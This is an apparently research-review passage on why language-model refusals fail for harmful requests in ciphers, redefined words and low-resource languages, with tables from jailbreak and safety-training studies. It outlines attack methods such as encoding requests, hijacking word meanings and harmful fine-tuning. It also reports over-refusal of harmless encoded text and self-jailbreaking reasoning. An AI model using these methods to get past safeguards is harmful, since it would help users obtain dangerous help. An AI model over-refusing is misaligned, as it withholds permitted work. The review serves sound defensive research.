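Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, measured when a redefined word takes on its new meaning. As a harmless example, suppose a story uses "umbrella" to mean a bicycle, and the owner pumps up the umbrella's tires and rides it to work. If the user then asks how to fix the umbrella's brakes, the model should interpret the question as being about a bicycle. In the study, the new meaning made an apparently innocent request harmful.

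The researchers used patching to read the word's meaning at each layer. They copied the word's activations into a separate prompt in which the model only had to repeat a word, then checked whether the model produced the ordinary word or the word it stood for. In Llama 3 8B, averaged over 29 requests, the ordinary meaning dominated in the early layers and the new meaning in the later ones. The ordinary meaning still dominated at layer 12, where the refusal direction controls refusal best.

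Yona and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the model doesn't refuse. The model may check for harm before the new meaning is available, which they compare to a software bug in which a program checks something, then uses it after it has changed. Alternatively, the new meaning may be mixed with remnants of the old one, so that it is clear enough for the model to answer the request but too weak to trigger a refusal.

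*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) cites research on questions that require two facts in succession, such as which state a city is in and then what that state's capital is. Models sometimes failed because they found the first fact too late, in layers that could no longer look up the second. Refusal could fail similarly if only certain layers can turn a harm signal into a refusal and the signal appears after them.

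The measurement at layer 12 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Changing the activations affects refusal most at that layer, but harm may still be able to trigger refusal in later layers. Yona and colleagues also measured meaning at the redefined word, whereas researchers usually measure the refusal direction at the tokens after the request. The new meaning can still reach those tokens in later layers.

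The model had also failed to refuse every one of the 29 requests. If the new meaning appeared just as late in redefined requests that the model did refuse, timing could not explain why it refused some and not others.

The results for the Gemma 3 models fit the mixed-signal explanation. Larger models refused more often when the prompt gave more examples of the word's new use, as would happen if the signal gradually rose past a threshold. But the results do not rule out an early check, because extra examples might also make the new meaning appear in earlier layers or give the model more chances to detect the harmful subject.

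Activation patching could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could copy the word's activations from a late layer into an early one, making the new meaning available sooner but no stronger. If refusal fails because the check comes too early, this should restore it, provided that the early layers can use activations from a late one. If refusal fails because the signal is too weak, strengthening the new meaning in the late layers should restore it without any change in timing.

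Whichever explanation is right, the redefined requests were in ordinary English, so refusal can fail even when the text doesn't look unusual. As with a cipher, the model has to construct the harmful meaning of these requests from the prompt.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A clear harm signal may not lead to refusal, because models seem to represent harm and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's request and the last token before the model's answer. The markers that end the user's turn come between them.

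When the model answered a harmful request, its internal representation at the end of the request resembled that of harmful requests it refused. Just before the answer, the representation resembled that of harmless requests it answered. The model apparently detected the harm, but this did not lead it to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues followed harmless requests with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model's activations along the harm direction tended to change its answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction could make the model refuse the request, but generally did not change its judgment that the request was harmless.

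*HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity between the harm and refusal directions varies with layer depth. In Llama 3.1 8B the two directions differ most in the late layers, and the study found a similar structure in five model families. A signal could therefore be strong along one direction and weak along the other, which complicates the idea of a single harm check.

The probes in the cipher experiments tested for harm, so their 80% AUC does not show how much of the harm signal carried through to refusal. Measuring both the harm and refusal directions in encoded requests would show where the signal was lost. If the harm signal was already weak at the end of the request, the problem would be in recognizing harm. If it was as strong there as in plain text but the refusal signal was weak just before the answer, the problem would be in the connection between recognizing harm and refusing.

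Fine-tuning the models on the cipher probably did not erase their concept of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's harm signal remained largely unchanged even after fine-tuning made it accept harmful requests. The 99% plain-text AUC in the cipher experiments is consistent with this finding.

### How safety training may connect them

An older experiment suggests why the connection between harm and refusal might not extend to a new form of text. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained a very small model on an artificial language. Each input named a task and gave a text to perform it on. Some combinations counted as unsafe, and safety training taught the model to respond to those with an empty token, which stood for a refusal. The researchers then calculated how this training had changed a layer's weights:

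ΔW = W after safety training − W before safety training

This change strongly affected the activations for unsafe inputs but barely affected those for safe ones. In one case, making the change larger than it originally was made the model more resistant to attacks without reducing its performance on safe inputs. Safety training thus seemed to add a small, specialized operation and leave the rest of the model mostly unchanged. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also separated safe and unsafe inputs more clearly after safety training.

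To simulate mismatched generalization, Jain and colleagues gave some tasks a second name that never appeared in safety training. The model could perform these tasks under either name. As the form-bound account predicts, unsafe inputs that used the second name produced activations resembling those of safe inputs, and safety training barely changed these activations.

However, the researchers analyzed only inputs that the model had failed to refuse, where a weak effect of the safety change is much less surprising than it would be across all inputs with the second name. A tiny model may also never have learned that the two names meant the same thing. The larger Llama model carried part of its plain-text harm signal over to the cipher, so the artificial language may exaggerate how strictly safety training depends on form.

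Lindsey and colleagues found signs of a more general connection in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied features, patterns of activations that often correspond to a recognizable concept. Features for specific dangers activated features for harmful requests in general, which led the model to refuse. The specific features were mostly active on text like that in pretraining, while the general ones typically responded to harmful requests in a conversation with an assistant. This suggests that pretraining teaches a model about many kinds of harm and that later training connects them to refusal. If so, the model would refuse an encoded request only if it activated the specific features strongly enough to activate the general ones.

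### A request recognized after the answer began

Lindsey and colleagues observed one case in which this chain started too late. A user had hidden the key word of a harmful request inside other words, so Claude 3.5 Haiku had to piece it together. The model wrote the hidden word, gave a sentence of harmful information and then refused to continue.

The researchers traced which features contributed to each token of the answer and found that the model had not represented the hidden word before writing it. Separate processes had each promoted a few of its letters, which formed the word only in the output. Similarly, a model could spell out "cake" from four clues without first representing a cake.

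Even after writing the word, the model did not immediately refuse. Two features related to harmful requests were active then, but only at about 30% and 10% of the strength they had when the user asked directly. Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model had recognized the subject but had not yet combined it with the user's request for instructions. It seems to have combined the two only when it restated the request at the start of its answer.

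Strengthening a feature for the complete request just after the hidden word could make the model refuse at once, but strengthening features for the subject alone raised the probability of refusal to no more than 6%. To refuse, the model therefore had to both recognize the dangerous word and represent what the user wanted to do with it.

Once the model had restated the request, features for the complete request were at roughly 80% of their usual strength, but the probability of a refusal was only about 5%. The model tended to finish its sentence and refuse at the start of the next one. A strong harm signal can therefore have little effect if it arrives after the model has started to comply.

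Something similar might happen with a cipher if the model decodes a request piece by piece and recognizes the whole only as it answers. If the answer is also encoded, restating the request may help less, because the restatement is in the cipher too. But the tracing covered only one request to one model, and the method misses parts of the computation, so it can't establish how often refusals fail in this way.

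Claude 3.5 Haiku responded differently when a request hid the same word in a simpler way, according to preliminary notes by Chen and Lindsey (2025) in *Circuits Updates*. It refused immediately, and apparently more often than when the user asked directly. Tracing showed no features for the complete harmful request, so the researchers tried a harmless request about the same subject. The model refused that too, although it answered the same question when the word was written normally.

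Chen and Lindsey could not find the cause. They speculate that the disguised spelling resembled attacks in the model's safety training, but found no direct evidence. The model's refusal of the harmless question does suggest that it was responding to the subject or its unusual spelling rather than to what the user wanted to do.

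## Recovering the plain text before answering

A model that writes out the plain text of an encoded request turns it into the kind of text that safety training covered. The model may then refuse as it learned to on ordinary text, even if it would rarely refuse when working only in the encoding. With a letter cipher, this step restored most of the missing refusals in one small model and nearly all of them in another. Reasoning models can take the same step on their own before they answer, but it does not always lead them to refuse.

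### Writing out every request

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues had the fine-tuned models write out the plain text of harmless questions but not of harmful requests. They skipped this step for harmful requests because they wanted to test whether refusal carried over to the cipher, and they expected that writing the request in plain text would simply trigger the refusal the model already had.

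To measure that effect, they trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B only on harmless material and had them write out every request in plain English before answering. With the one-letter shift, a model that received "Ipx ep J cblf csfbe?" would first write "How do I bake bread?" The table gives harmful-compliance rates on two sets of requests. The last column shows how the versions that write out every request behave when requests are in ordinary English.

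| Model | Requests | Encoded, main format | Encoded, written out first | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AdvBench | 40.3% | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | HarmBench | 46.0% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 7B | AdvBench | 49.3% | 20.7% | 17.7% |
| Gemma 7B | HarmBench | 48.0% | 12.7% | 8.0% |

Writing out the request closed about 60% to 70% of the gap between cipher and plain text for Llama and about 90% for Gemma. Accuracy in the cipher changed by no more than three points on any of the three benchmarks, so the drop in compliance was not due to the models becoming worse at using the cipher.

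Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4-1106, which no one had fine-tuned on the notation, also complied with far fewer harmful database-style queries when it first restated them in ordinary language.

Plain text may not be the only reason the step works. Writing out the request also gives the model more time to decode it before answering, so the overload hypothesis also predicts fewer harmful answers. A control could have the model first rephrase the request within the cipher, which would give it the extra time without any plain text. If refusals still returned, plain text would not be essential.

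### Why some compliance remained

Gemma still complied with 20.7% of the AdvBench requests when it had to write them out in plain text before answering. It complied with 17.7% when the requests were given in plain text, and the difference is about the size of the variation between runs. Llama's result is harder to explain, because it refused nearly everything given in plain text but still complied with 14.3% of the requests it had to write out first.

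Decoding errors are an obvious suspect. If d is the share of requests that the model writes out correctly, p its compliance rate for those, and c its compliance rate for the rest, then

overall compliance = d × p + (1 − d) × c

In the experiments on Llama's layers, the model recovered 85.3% of benchmark questions. Suppose it did equally well here and treated every correctly recovered request as it treats plain text. Suppose also that it complied with the others as often as it did when it answered directly, which was 41.3%. The result would be

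0.853 × 2.3% + 0.147 × 41.3% ≈ 8.0%

This is well below 14.3%, so Llama probably complied with some requests after writing them out correctly. The estimate is rough because the 85.3% comes from a version of the model also trained on harmful examples, and because short requests may be easier to decode than exam questions. But easier decoding would leave even more of the compliance unexplained.

One possible reason a model fails to refuse a harmful request after decoding it is that the plain text appears in the model's own answer, which is already under way. In most safety training examples, the harmful request is in the user's message and the refusal comes at the start of the answer. In a related case involving a hidden word, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized the request but finished its sentence before refusing.

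The fine-tuning may also have taught the model to answer helpfully rather than refuse after recovering the text, since every training example followed the recovered text with a helpful answer in the cipher and none with a refusal. A refusal would also have to begin in the cipher, and GPT-4 refused Base64 requests less often when it had to answer in Base64 too.

Researchers could test these explanations by moving the recovered text into a new user message, or by letting the model answer in English. If moving the text lowered compliance to the plain-text rate, the text's position would explain the difference. If only answering in English did so, the encoded answer would explain it.

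A model may also be able to act on a request that it can't write out. In their main format, Li and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to recover the question. When they dropped the recovery step for harmless questions too, accuracy in the cipher rose by about 3 to 8 points, and some answers based on a partial or mistaken reading counted as correct. A safeguard that relies on accurate recovery would miss harmful requests that a model understands only approximately.

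### Refusing to decode and refusing to help

A model can also refuse to write out the plain text. Suppose a teacher finds a threatening note in Morse code and asks a model to decode it. The model can help the teacher by decoding the note, without helping anyone carry out the threat. A test that only counts refusals would give the same safety score to a model that refuses to decode the note and a model that decodes it but declines to help with the threat.

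Maskey and colleagues tested decoding separately in five models from 2024. For each of nine ciphers, they used 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful requests and 100 harmful answers, and asked the models only to recover the plain text. They then calculated

Δ = decoding score for harmless texts − decoding score for harmful requests

A large positive Δ suggests that a model refuses to decode harmful requests, but it could also mean that those requests were harder to decode. Comparing exact match with BLEU helps distinguish these explanations. Exact match is the share of texts recovered perfectly, while BLEU measures how many words and phrases the output shares with the original, from 0 to 1. A refusal reduces both scores for a text to about zero, whereas a small decoding mistake reduces exact match to zero but usually leaves much of the BLEU score.

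| Model | Cipher | Exact match, harmless | Exact match, harmful requests | BLEU, harmless | BLEU, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Caesar | 99% | 64% | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Morse | 95% | 61% | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reversed alphabet | 90% | 58% | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | Caesar | 90% | 76% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | Morse | 86% | 86% | 0.96 | 0.95 |

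In the Caesar cipher and Morse code, Claude's BLEU and exact-match scores both fell by about a third, as would happen if it refused to decode about one harmful request in three and decoded the others as usual. With the reversed alphabet, BLEU fell much less than exact match, so small errors probably explain most of the drop. GPT-4o decoded nearly all the harmful requests, at least approximately.

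Maskey and colleagues conclude that safety training makes most models avoid harmful instructions in ciphers. Claude's results support this, but the evidence from the other models is weaker. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large could hardly decode the harmless texts, so we can learn little about refusal from their results. The harmless texts also differed from the harmful ones in style and length.

Claude decoded 78% of the harmful answers in the Caesar cipher, compared with 64% of the harmful requests. Most of the answers were just short openings that promised to help, so they contained little to withhold. This may explain why Claude decoded them more often, even though a harmful answer could reveal dangerous information and a request reveals only what someone wanted.

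None of these scores measures whether a model would have carried out a request after decoding it. Handa and colleagues' results for GPT-4o in Base64 come closer. The model decoded every harmful request but complied with only a tenth of them, so a model can show that it has read a harmful request and still decline to help.

### Filters before and after decoding

Maskey and colleagues also added safeguards to GPT-4o. One used Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to check either the encoded input or the decoded output. Another blocked input to which a language model assigned very low probability, and a third had GPT-4o review its own output. The table shows the share of Caesar-cipher texts that GPT-4o still decoded exactly.

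| Safeguard | Harmless texts | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 76% | 95% |
| Improbable-text filter on the input | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama Guard on the input | 88% | 73% | 93% |
| Llama Guard on the output | 91% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-4o reviews its output | 94% | 10% | 5% |

Llama Guard had almost no effect on encoded input, but it blocked most of the harmful text after GPT-4o decoded it. Together, the two models could therefore stop harmful content written in a cipher, even though Llama Guard's ability to recognize harm did not extend to that cipher.

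A single model that decodes a request and then refuses may be using one ability to produce the plain text and another to respond to it. Refusal after decoding therefore shows that the model can refuse once it has the plain text, but not that refusal is tied to a request's meaning in every form the model understands. If it were, as the meaning-bound account holds, Llama 3 8B should have refused just as reliably without first writing out the plain text.

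The difference matters whenever a model can act without restating the request. Requests in some small notations have no original sentence to recover, so the model has to compose one and may leave out what makes the request harmful. Output filters also need text they can read, and in Li and colleagues' experiments the answers were in the cipher, so a filter would have had to decode them first.

### Refusing harmless encoded text

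Safeguards can wrongly block harmless requests just because they are encoded. The improbable-text filter cut the share of harmless Caesar-cipher texts that GPT-4o decoded exactly from 90% to 10%, yet it let Morse code through, harmful or not. Claude 4 Sonnet tended to withhold answers to encoded exam questions, and GPT-5.3 Instant tended to refuse in English instead of replying in the encoding. Both may be milder cases of the same problem.

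Safeguards may also react to alarming content when the task is harmless. When users asked only for a decoding, Llama Guard let harmless decoded texts through but blocked most of those containing harmful requests, so the teacher with the threatening note would have received no answer.

Decoding a request before answering should make a model less likely to refuse harmless requests because they are encoded, since a soup recipe looks harmless once decoded. It could also make the model more likely to refuse harmless help with a text that contains alarming words, because decoding reveals them. A test of encoded refusal therefore needs both ordinary harmless requests and requests for harmless help with alarming text. Maskey and colleagues suggest that a check on the input should warn the model about possible harm instead of ending the conversation. The model could then decode the text and decide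 what help to give, though they did not build or test such a system.

### Training models to reason over safety rules

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate work, before they answer. If they decode a request there, they recover its plain text without an explicit recovery step. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train such models, including o1, to apply written safety rules in their reasoning:

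1. Developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They show a model the relevant safety rules along with each training prompt and collect answers whose reasoning refers to those rules. A second model that knows the rules filters out poor examples.
3. They remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the reasoning model on the remaining examples, so that it learns both the rules and how to reason about them.
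4. In reinforcement learning, a model with access to the rules scores the answers.

Earlier methods used written rules only to decide which answers counted as good, and the trained model had to infer the rules from examples. Learning the rules directly could help with encodings. For instance, a rule against helping someone evade the police does not depend on how the request is written, so the model can apply it once it has decoded the request in its reasoning.

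In an example from OpenAI, a user writes in ROT13 to ask how to hide payments from the police. o1 decodes the message letter by letter in its chain of thought, writes it out in English, considers the relevant policy and refuses. In 2023, GPT-4 misunderstood most harmful requests in the same cipher.

The example shows that a model can recover the plain text and then refuse, but one selected conversation can't show how often this happens. The cipher is also well known, and o1's reasoning treats its use as a sign that the user is trying to get around the policy. The refusal may therefore depend partly on suspicion of the cipher. Giving o1 a harmless question in the same cipher would show whether that suspicion alone can make it refuse.

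OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that looked harmful. It also reports that the training generalized strongly to unfamiliar safety situations. These results are evidence about new encodings only to the extent that the safety training left out encoded prompts.

Later work supports the general approach, though not specifically for encodings. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) argues that ordinary refusal training relies on superficial shortcuts, and reports that training models to reason about safety made them more robust to unfamiliar attacks. But such training may not remove every unsafe tendency. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior to the base model, the model as it was before this training.

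### When reasoning leads to compliance

Better reasoning can also weaken refusal. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that models trained to reason about mathematics or code sometimes used their reasoning to get around their safety training, for example by assuming that the user had a harmless purpose. This happened even though the new training material was harmless. A model that reasons like this could recover the plain text of a harmful request perfectly and still comply.

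Yong and Bach did not study encodings, but such training might also help a model read harder ciphers without strengthening its refusal in them.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet can both reason, but they did not always refuse harmful requests after learning Li and colleagues' cipher from a prompt. Li and colleagues kept each provider's default reasoning settings, so their results do not show how much reasoning helped or hurt.

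A direct test would be to give the same model the same encoded requests with reasoning turned on and off, and record whether the chain of thought contained the plain text. If most harmful answers came after chains of thought that didn't contain it, developers could try to make the model recover the plain text more reliably. If harmful answers were just as common when the model had recovered the text correctly, the problem would be how it judged the request.

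For low-resource languages, the equivalent of recovering the plain text is translating the request into English, or at least reasoning about it in English. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a report on a five-week project, questions whether English reasoning is enough. The project adapted a safety training method that uses about a thousand examples with written reasoning for a small reasoning model in several languages. Translating both the prompts and the reasoning worked better than translating only the prompts, often even on English tests.

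The result comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which may have had trouble switching languages between the prompt and its reasoning. Larger models may switch more easily. A model can also understand a natural language directly from pretraining, without translating it first, so training it to reason safely in English may not affect its answers when it doesn't reason in English first.

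## Teaching refusal in additional languages and encodings

If a model refuses an encoded request only after writing out the plain text, it is safe only when it takes that step. Developers could instead train it to refuse in the encoding itself, but users can invent encodings faster than developers can train on them, so the training would have to generalize to new ones. How far it generalizes seems to depend on what the model lacks. After researchers removed refusal from two models, training in English alone restored most of it in eleven other European languages. But training on extra refusals in plain English had almost no effect on refusal in a letter cipher.

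### The same refusals in plain text and in a cipher

Li and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They taught Llama 3 8B a cipher using harmless material, and the model complied with 40.3% of harmful requests written in the cipher. The material contained no refusals of harmful requests, so training on it might have weakened the model's tendency to refuse. To check, they trained two more versions with refusals as a tenth of the material. Both versions got the same refusal examples, one in plain text and the other in the cipher.

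| Refusal examples in training | ARC-Challenge, encoded | GSM8K, encoded | Harmful compliance, plain text | Harmful compliance, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 64.3% | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| In plain text | 71.7% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 38.3% |
| In the cipher | 73.3% | 65.3% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

One way to read these figures is as the share of the original gap between cipher and plain text that the training closed:

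share closed = (encoded rate before − encoded rate after) / (encoded rate before − plain-text rate before)

For the encoded examples this is (40.3 − 8.3) / (40.3 − 1.7), or about 83%. For the plain-text examples it is about 5%, which is well within the variation between runs.

The comparison rules out a shortage of refusal examples as the main cause, because the version with plain-text refusals had just as many, and a general loss of refusal, because every version still refused nearly all plain-text requests. The model also did not become safer by getting worse at the cipher, since its benchmark scores hardly changed.

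However, the plain-text examples had little left to teach. Fine-tuning changes a model mostly where its predictions are wrong. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, a training example pushes that token's score up in proportion to

1 − p

Training on a refusal pushes the model toward refusing in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusal the model already assigns. This is 0.02 when p = 0.98 and 0.90 when p = 0.10. A model that already refuses in plain text therefore learns little from more plain-text refusals. The experiment does not show what would happen if a model learned the cipher first and refusal afterwards.

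The encoded examples may also have taught the model both to decline encoded harmful requests and to phrase refusals in the cipher. A control could train the model on encoded refusals of harmless but impossible requests, such as a request for next week's lottery numbers. If this also reduced compliance with harmful requests, part of the problem would have been difficulty phrasing refusals in the cipher.

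### Variants and invented languages

Li and colleagues trained and tested refusal in the same cipher, so their 8.3% does not show whether refusal would extend to another cipher. Long and colleagues (2026) studied language games, which are rules for changing words, like Pig Latin, and found that safety fine-tuning on one game failed to carry over to slight variants of it. If the model can still read those variants, this is especially discouraging, because refusal would presumably be even less likely to carry over to a completely different encoding.

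In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) taught a Llama 3 chat model new languages from harmless instructions, without adding any refusals, and measured how well it still refused harmful requests. The first language was Newari, spoken by a small population in Nepal. The second, Reverse Newari, spells each Newari word backward and replaces digits with symbols. The third writes English in Devanagari, the script used for Newari and Hindi. The last two are really encodings, since neither has a grammar of its own. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests drew unsafe answers.

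| Training material | Requests in English | Requests in the new language |
|---|---|---|
| Newari | 32 | 44 |
| Reverse Newari | 28 | 65 |
| English in Devanagari letters | 32 | 59 |
| Newari, with translation pairs | 44 | 49 |
| Reverse Newari, with translation pairs | 42 | 67 |

Unsafe answers were much more common in Reverse Newari than in Newari, although the two models behaved about the same in English. Newari shares vocabulary with Nepali and Hindi, and reversing the spelling hides the shared words. Refusal may therefore carry over to Newari partly through related languages that the model already knows. But the two models were trained separately, so the comparison is only suggestive.

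Practice in translation did not improve refusal in the new language for the two models that Upadhayay and Behzadan tested. They used a tenth of the data to make pairs of English and new-language sentences. Unsafe answers in English rose from 32 to 44 for one model and from 28 to 42 for the other, and English answers became more harmful on average. The closer link between the languages seems to have weakened refusal in English.

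English refusal does not always weaken this much. After Li and colleagues taught a Llama model a cipher using harmless material, it complied with only 1.7% of plain-text requests. The two studies used different training data, requests and judges, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

Upadhayay and Behzadan also tested commercial models. A version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on harmless examples gave 7 unsafe answers in English and 31 in the new language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which learned a new language from its prompt alone, gave 57 unsafe answers in that language. Its count for English is zero in the paper's text but 100 in the table, apparently because of a mistake in the columns.

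### English training that changed other languages

Training in English can also change a model's behavior in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models to prefer the nontoxic one in pairs of English text continuations. The models then continued prompts in 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers trained less than 2% of the weights in the larger models, which probably explains their proportionally smaller drops.

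They traced the spread to the models' MLP layers. Each of these layers adds up the contributions of many neurons:

MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here aⱼ is how strongly neuron j responds to the text so far, and vⱼ is what the neuron adds to the activations, which makes some next tokens more likely. Some neurons responded to toxic prompts in many languages, and their vⱼ promoted toxic words in many languages. The English training weakened these neurons' responses, and toxicity fell wherever the model relied on them. It fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, possibly because mGPT represents these languages less like English.

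Avoiding toxic words is easier than refusing, because a model can do it without judging what a user wants. Reducing the activity of neurons that promote toxic words might also fail in a new cipher. Pretraining gives a model neurons that promote insults in Spanish, but none that promote an insult's encoded spelling in a cipher the model has never seen. The method would help only if the model still used its existing neurons to choose what to encode.

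In an earlier study, *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the loss of refusal can spread just as widely. They fine-tuned open models on harmful questions and answers in English, then asked them 200 harmful questions in other languages. The table shows the share of these questions that the models answered.

| Model | Chinese, before | Chinese, after | French, before | French, after |
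|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 19.5% | 98.5% | 19.0% | 92.5% |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 7.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% | 97.0% |

Yang and colleagues also tested the models on topics left out of the training. The models had therefore largely stopped refusing, rather than just learning to answer particular English questions.

### Refusal training in several languages

Researchers have since tested whether refusal learned in one language spreads to others. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* starts with two Llama 3.1 models that had their refusal direction already removed by others, and retrains them on 2,889 pairs of answers per language, where the preferred answer is always a refusal. The table shows average harmful-compliance rates in the six languages that the study counts as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

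| Languages in refusal training | Training pairs | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

The study concludes that refusal training in English alone is not enough. The larger model's results support this, particularly in Slovenian, where it complied with 19.8% of requests after English-only training. But the smaller model did slightly better with English alone than with all 12 languages. The training sets also differed in size, so the larger model may have benefited from more examples rather than more languages. A fairer comparison would keep the total number of training pairs the same.

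Even for the larger model, training in English removed nearly 90% of the harmful compliance in other languages. That is far more transfer than Li and colleagues found between plain text and their cipher. However, every training pair favored a refusal, so tests on harmless requests would be needed to rule out that the models had just become more likely to refuse in general.

The source language also mattered. When the researchers trained the 8B model on one language at a time, refusal spread best from English and worst from Latvian and Lithuanian. Ivanova found a similar asymmetry in refusal directions. They transferred broadly from languages in which a model refused at least fairly often, but not reliably from those in which it rarely refused. A new cipher would probably be a bad source too, because a model's grasp of it is recent and narrow.

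How well safety training generalizes across languages also depends on the model. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), Gemma 2 9B complied with 1.16% of the harmful requests in a multilingual version of AdvBench after safety training only in high-resource languages. After the same kind of training, Qwen3 8B complied with 5.88% of those requests and 23.39% of the requests in MultiJail.

Neuwinger and colleagues built a much larger training set, with more than a million prompts in 44 languages. To avoid asking a model to translate harmful requests, they replaced the harmful words with labeled blanks, translated the rest, and then filled the blanks in the target language. They also filled the same blanks with innocent words to create harmless counterparts. They report that training on this data improved resistance to harmful requests and reduced mistaken refusals in multilingual tests.

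Their tests of existing models show why both measures matter. Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-20b each complied with only 0.4% of translated harmful requests, but Qwen refused 3.5% of the harmless counterparts and gpt-oss refused 31.8%. Between two versions of Apertus 8B, harmful compliance fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

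### Why refusal may be easier to lose than to gain

The common refusal direction suggests that a model uses the same step to turn recognized harm into a refusal in many languages. If so, damage to that step can remove refusal in all of them at once. To refuse harmful requests in a new language or encoding, however, the model also has to be able to read the requests and recognize the harm in them.

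*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) found considerable overlap between the weights that matter for safety in different languages. Harmful fine-tuning in one language disturbed the safety weights of other languages more than it disturbed weights that served other purposes, including helpful answers.

Compliance is also easier to teach than refusal, because most later training already teaches a model to answer what users ask. Refusal is an exception to that habit, and refusal training has to teach the model when the exception applies, while harmful fine-tuning only has to remove it.

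But gains in refusal do not always spread less than losses. In the two Llama models with no refusal direction, English training restored refusal in many languages, perhaps because it repaired a step that all the languages used. In the cipher experiment, that shared step still worked, since the model refused nearly every plain-text request. The model did not reliably connect encoded harmful requests to refusal, and more plain-text training would not teach it to. How far a change in refusal spreads may therefore depend less on whether the model gains or loses refusal than on whether training changes a shared step.

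The same idea could explain why a loss of refusal is sometimes mostly limited to one encoding. In Li and colleagues' work, training Llama 3 8B on harmful examples in the cipher barely weakened its plain-text refusals. The model could fit these examples by changing how it responded to the cipher. Yang and colleagues used English examples, which conflicted with refusals their model had learned in English, so fitting them required changing how it responded to English.

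Fine-tuning on harmless data has less predictable effects. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and training data in nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some combinations of training and test language, but the changes were uneven, and scores for general ability did not predict them. Fine-tuning in languages other than English often changed the model's internal representations less than fine-tuning in English did, but could still push a model toward complying or refusing too much.

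Researchers could test the shared-step explanation by removing the refusal direction from Li and colleagues' cipher-trained model and then teaching it to refuse again using only plain English. If the explanation is right, harmful compliance in the cipher should rise well above 40% after the removal and return to roughly that level after the retraining. If it fell close to the plain-text rate, English training would have generalized to the cipher, and the earlier failure would have occurred because the model had nothing left to learn from the examples.

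### Why a list of encodings cannot be complete

Developers could respond to each new encoding by adding it to the safety training, but they would never finish. In a letter substitution, the letter A can become any of 26 letters, B any of the remaining 25, and so on:

26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 = 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶

A 26-letter alphabet has 26! possible letter substitutions, about 1.5 × 10²⁶ of which change every letter. Working through all 26! at a billion per second would take nearly 13 billion years. Other encodings replace letters with pairs of characters or codes of varying length, change the order of the text, or introduce new words and grammar.

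The large number of possible encodings does not make general refusal impossible. English allows more sentences than anyone could list, yet models learn to refuse harmful requests in wordings they have never seen. Gemini 3 Flash could also read an arbitrary substitution after seeing examples in its prompt. Safety training on a sample of encodings would have to generalize equally well, so that the model refuses harmful requests in any encoding it can learn to read.

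Tests can rely on samples too, within limits. Suppose a share p of all letter substitutions would make a model fail a safety test. The chance that n randomly chosen substitutions all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3 / n

If 100 random letter substitutions all pass, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all such substitutions would fail. This bound doesn't apply to other families of encodings. It also offers limited protection against a user who keeps trying new random encodings, as Huang and colleagues did, because 3% of the 26! possible substitutions is still about 10²⁵.

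### What would count as general transfer

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield et al., 2025) proposes an intermediate research goal of making models equally safe on inputs that have the same meaning, which is more tractable than defending against every attack. The paper's safeguard refused more harmful inputs without refusing too many harmless ones. For encodings, the corresponding goal would be a model that refuses harmful requests about as well in a newly learned encoding as in plain text.

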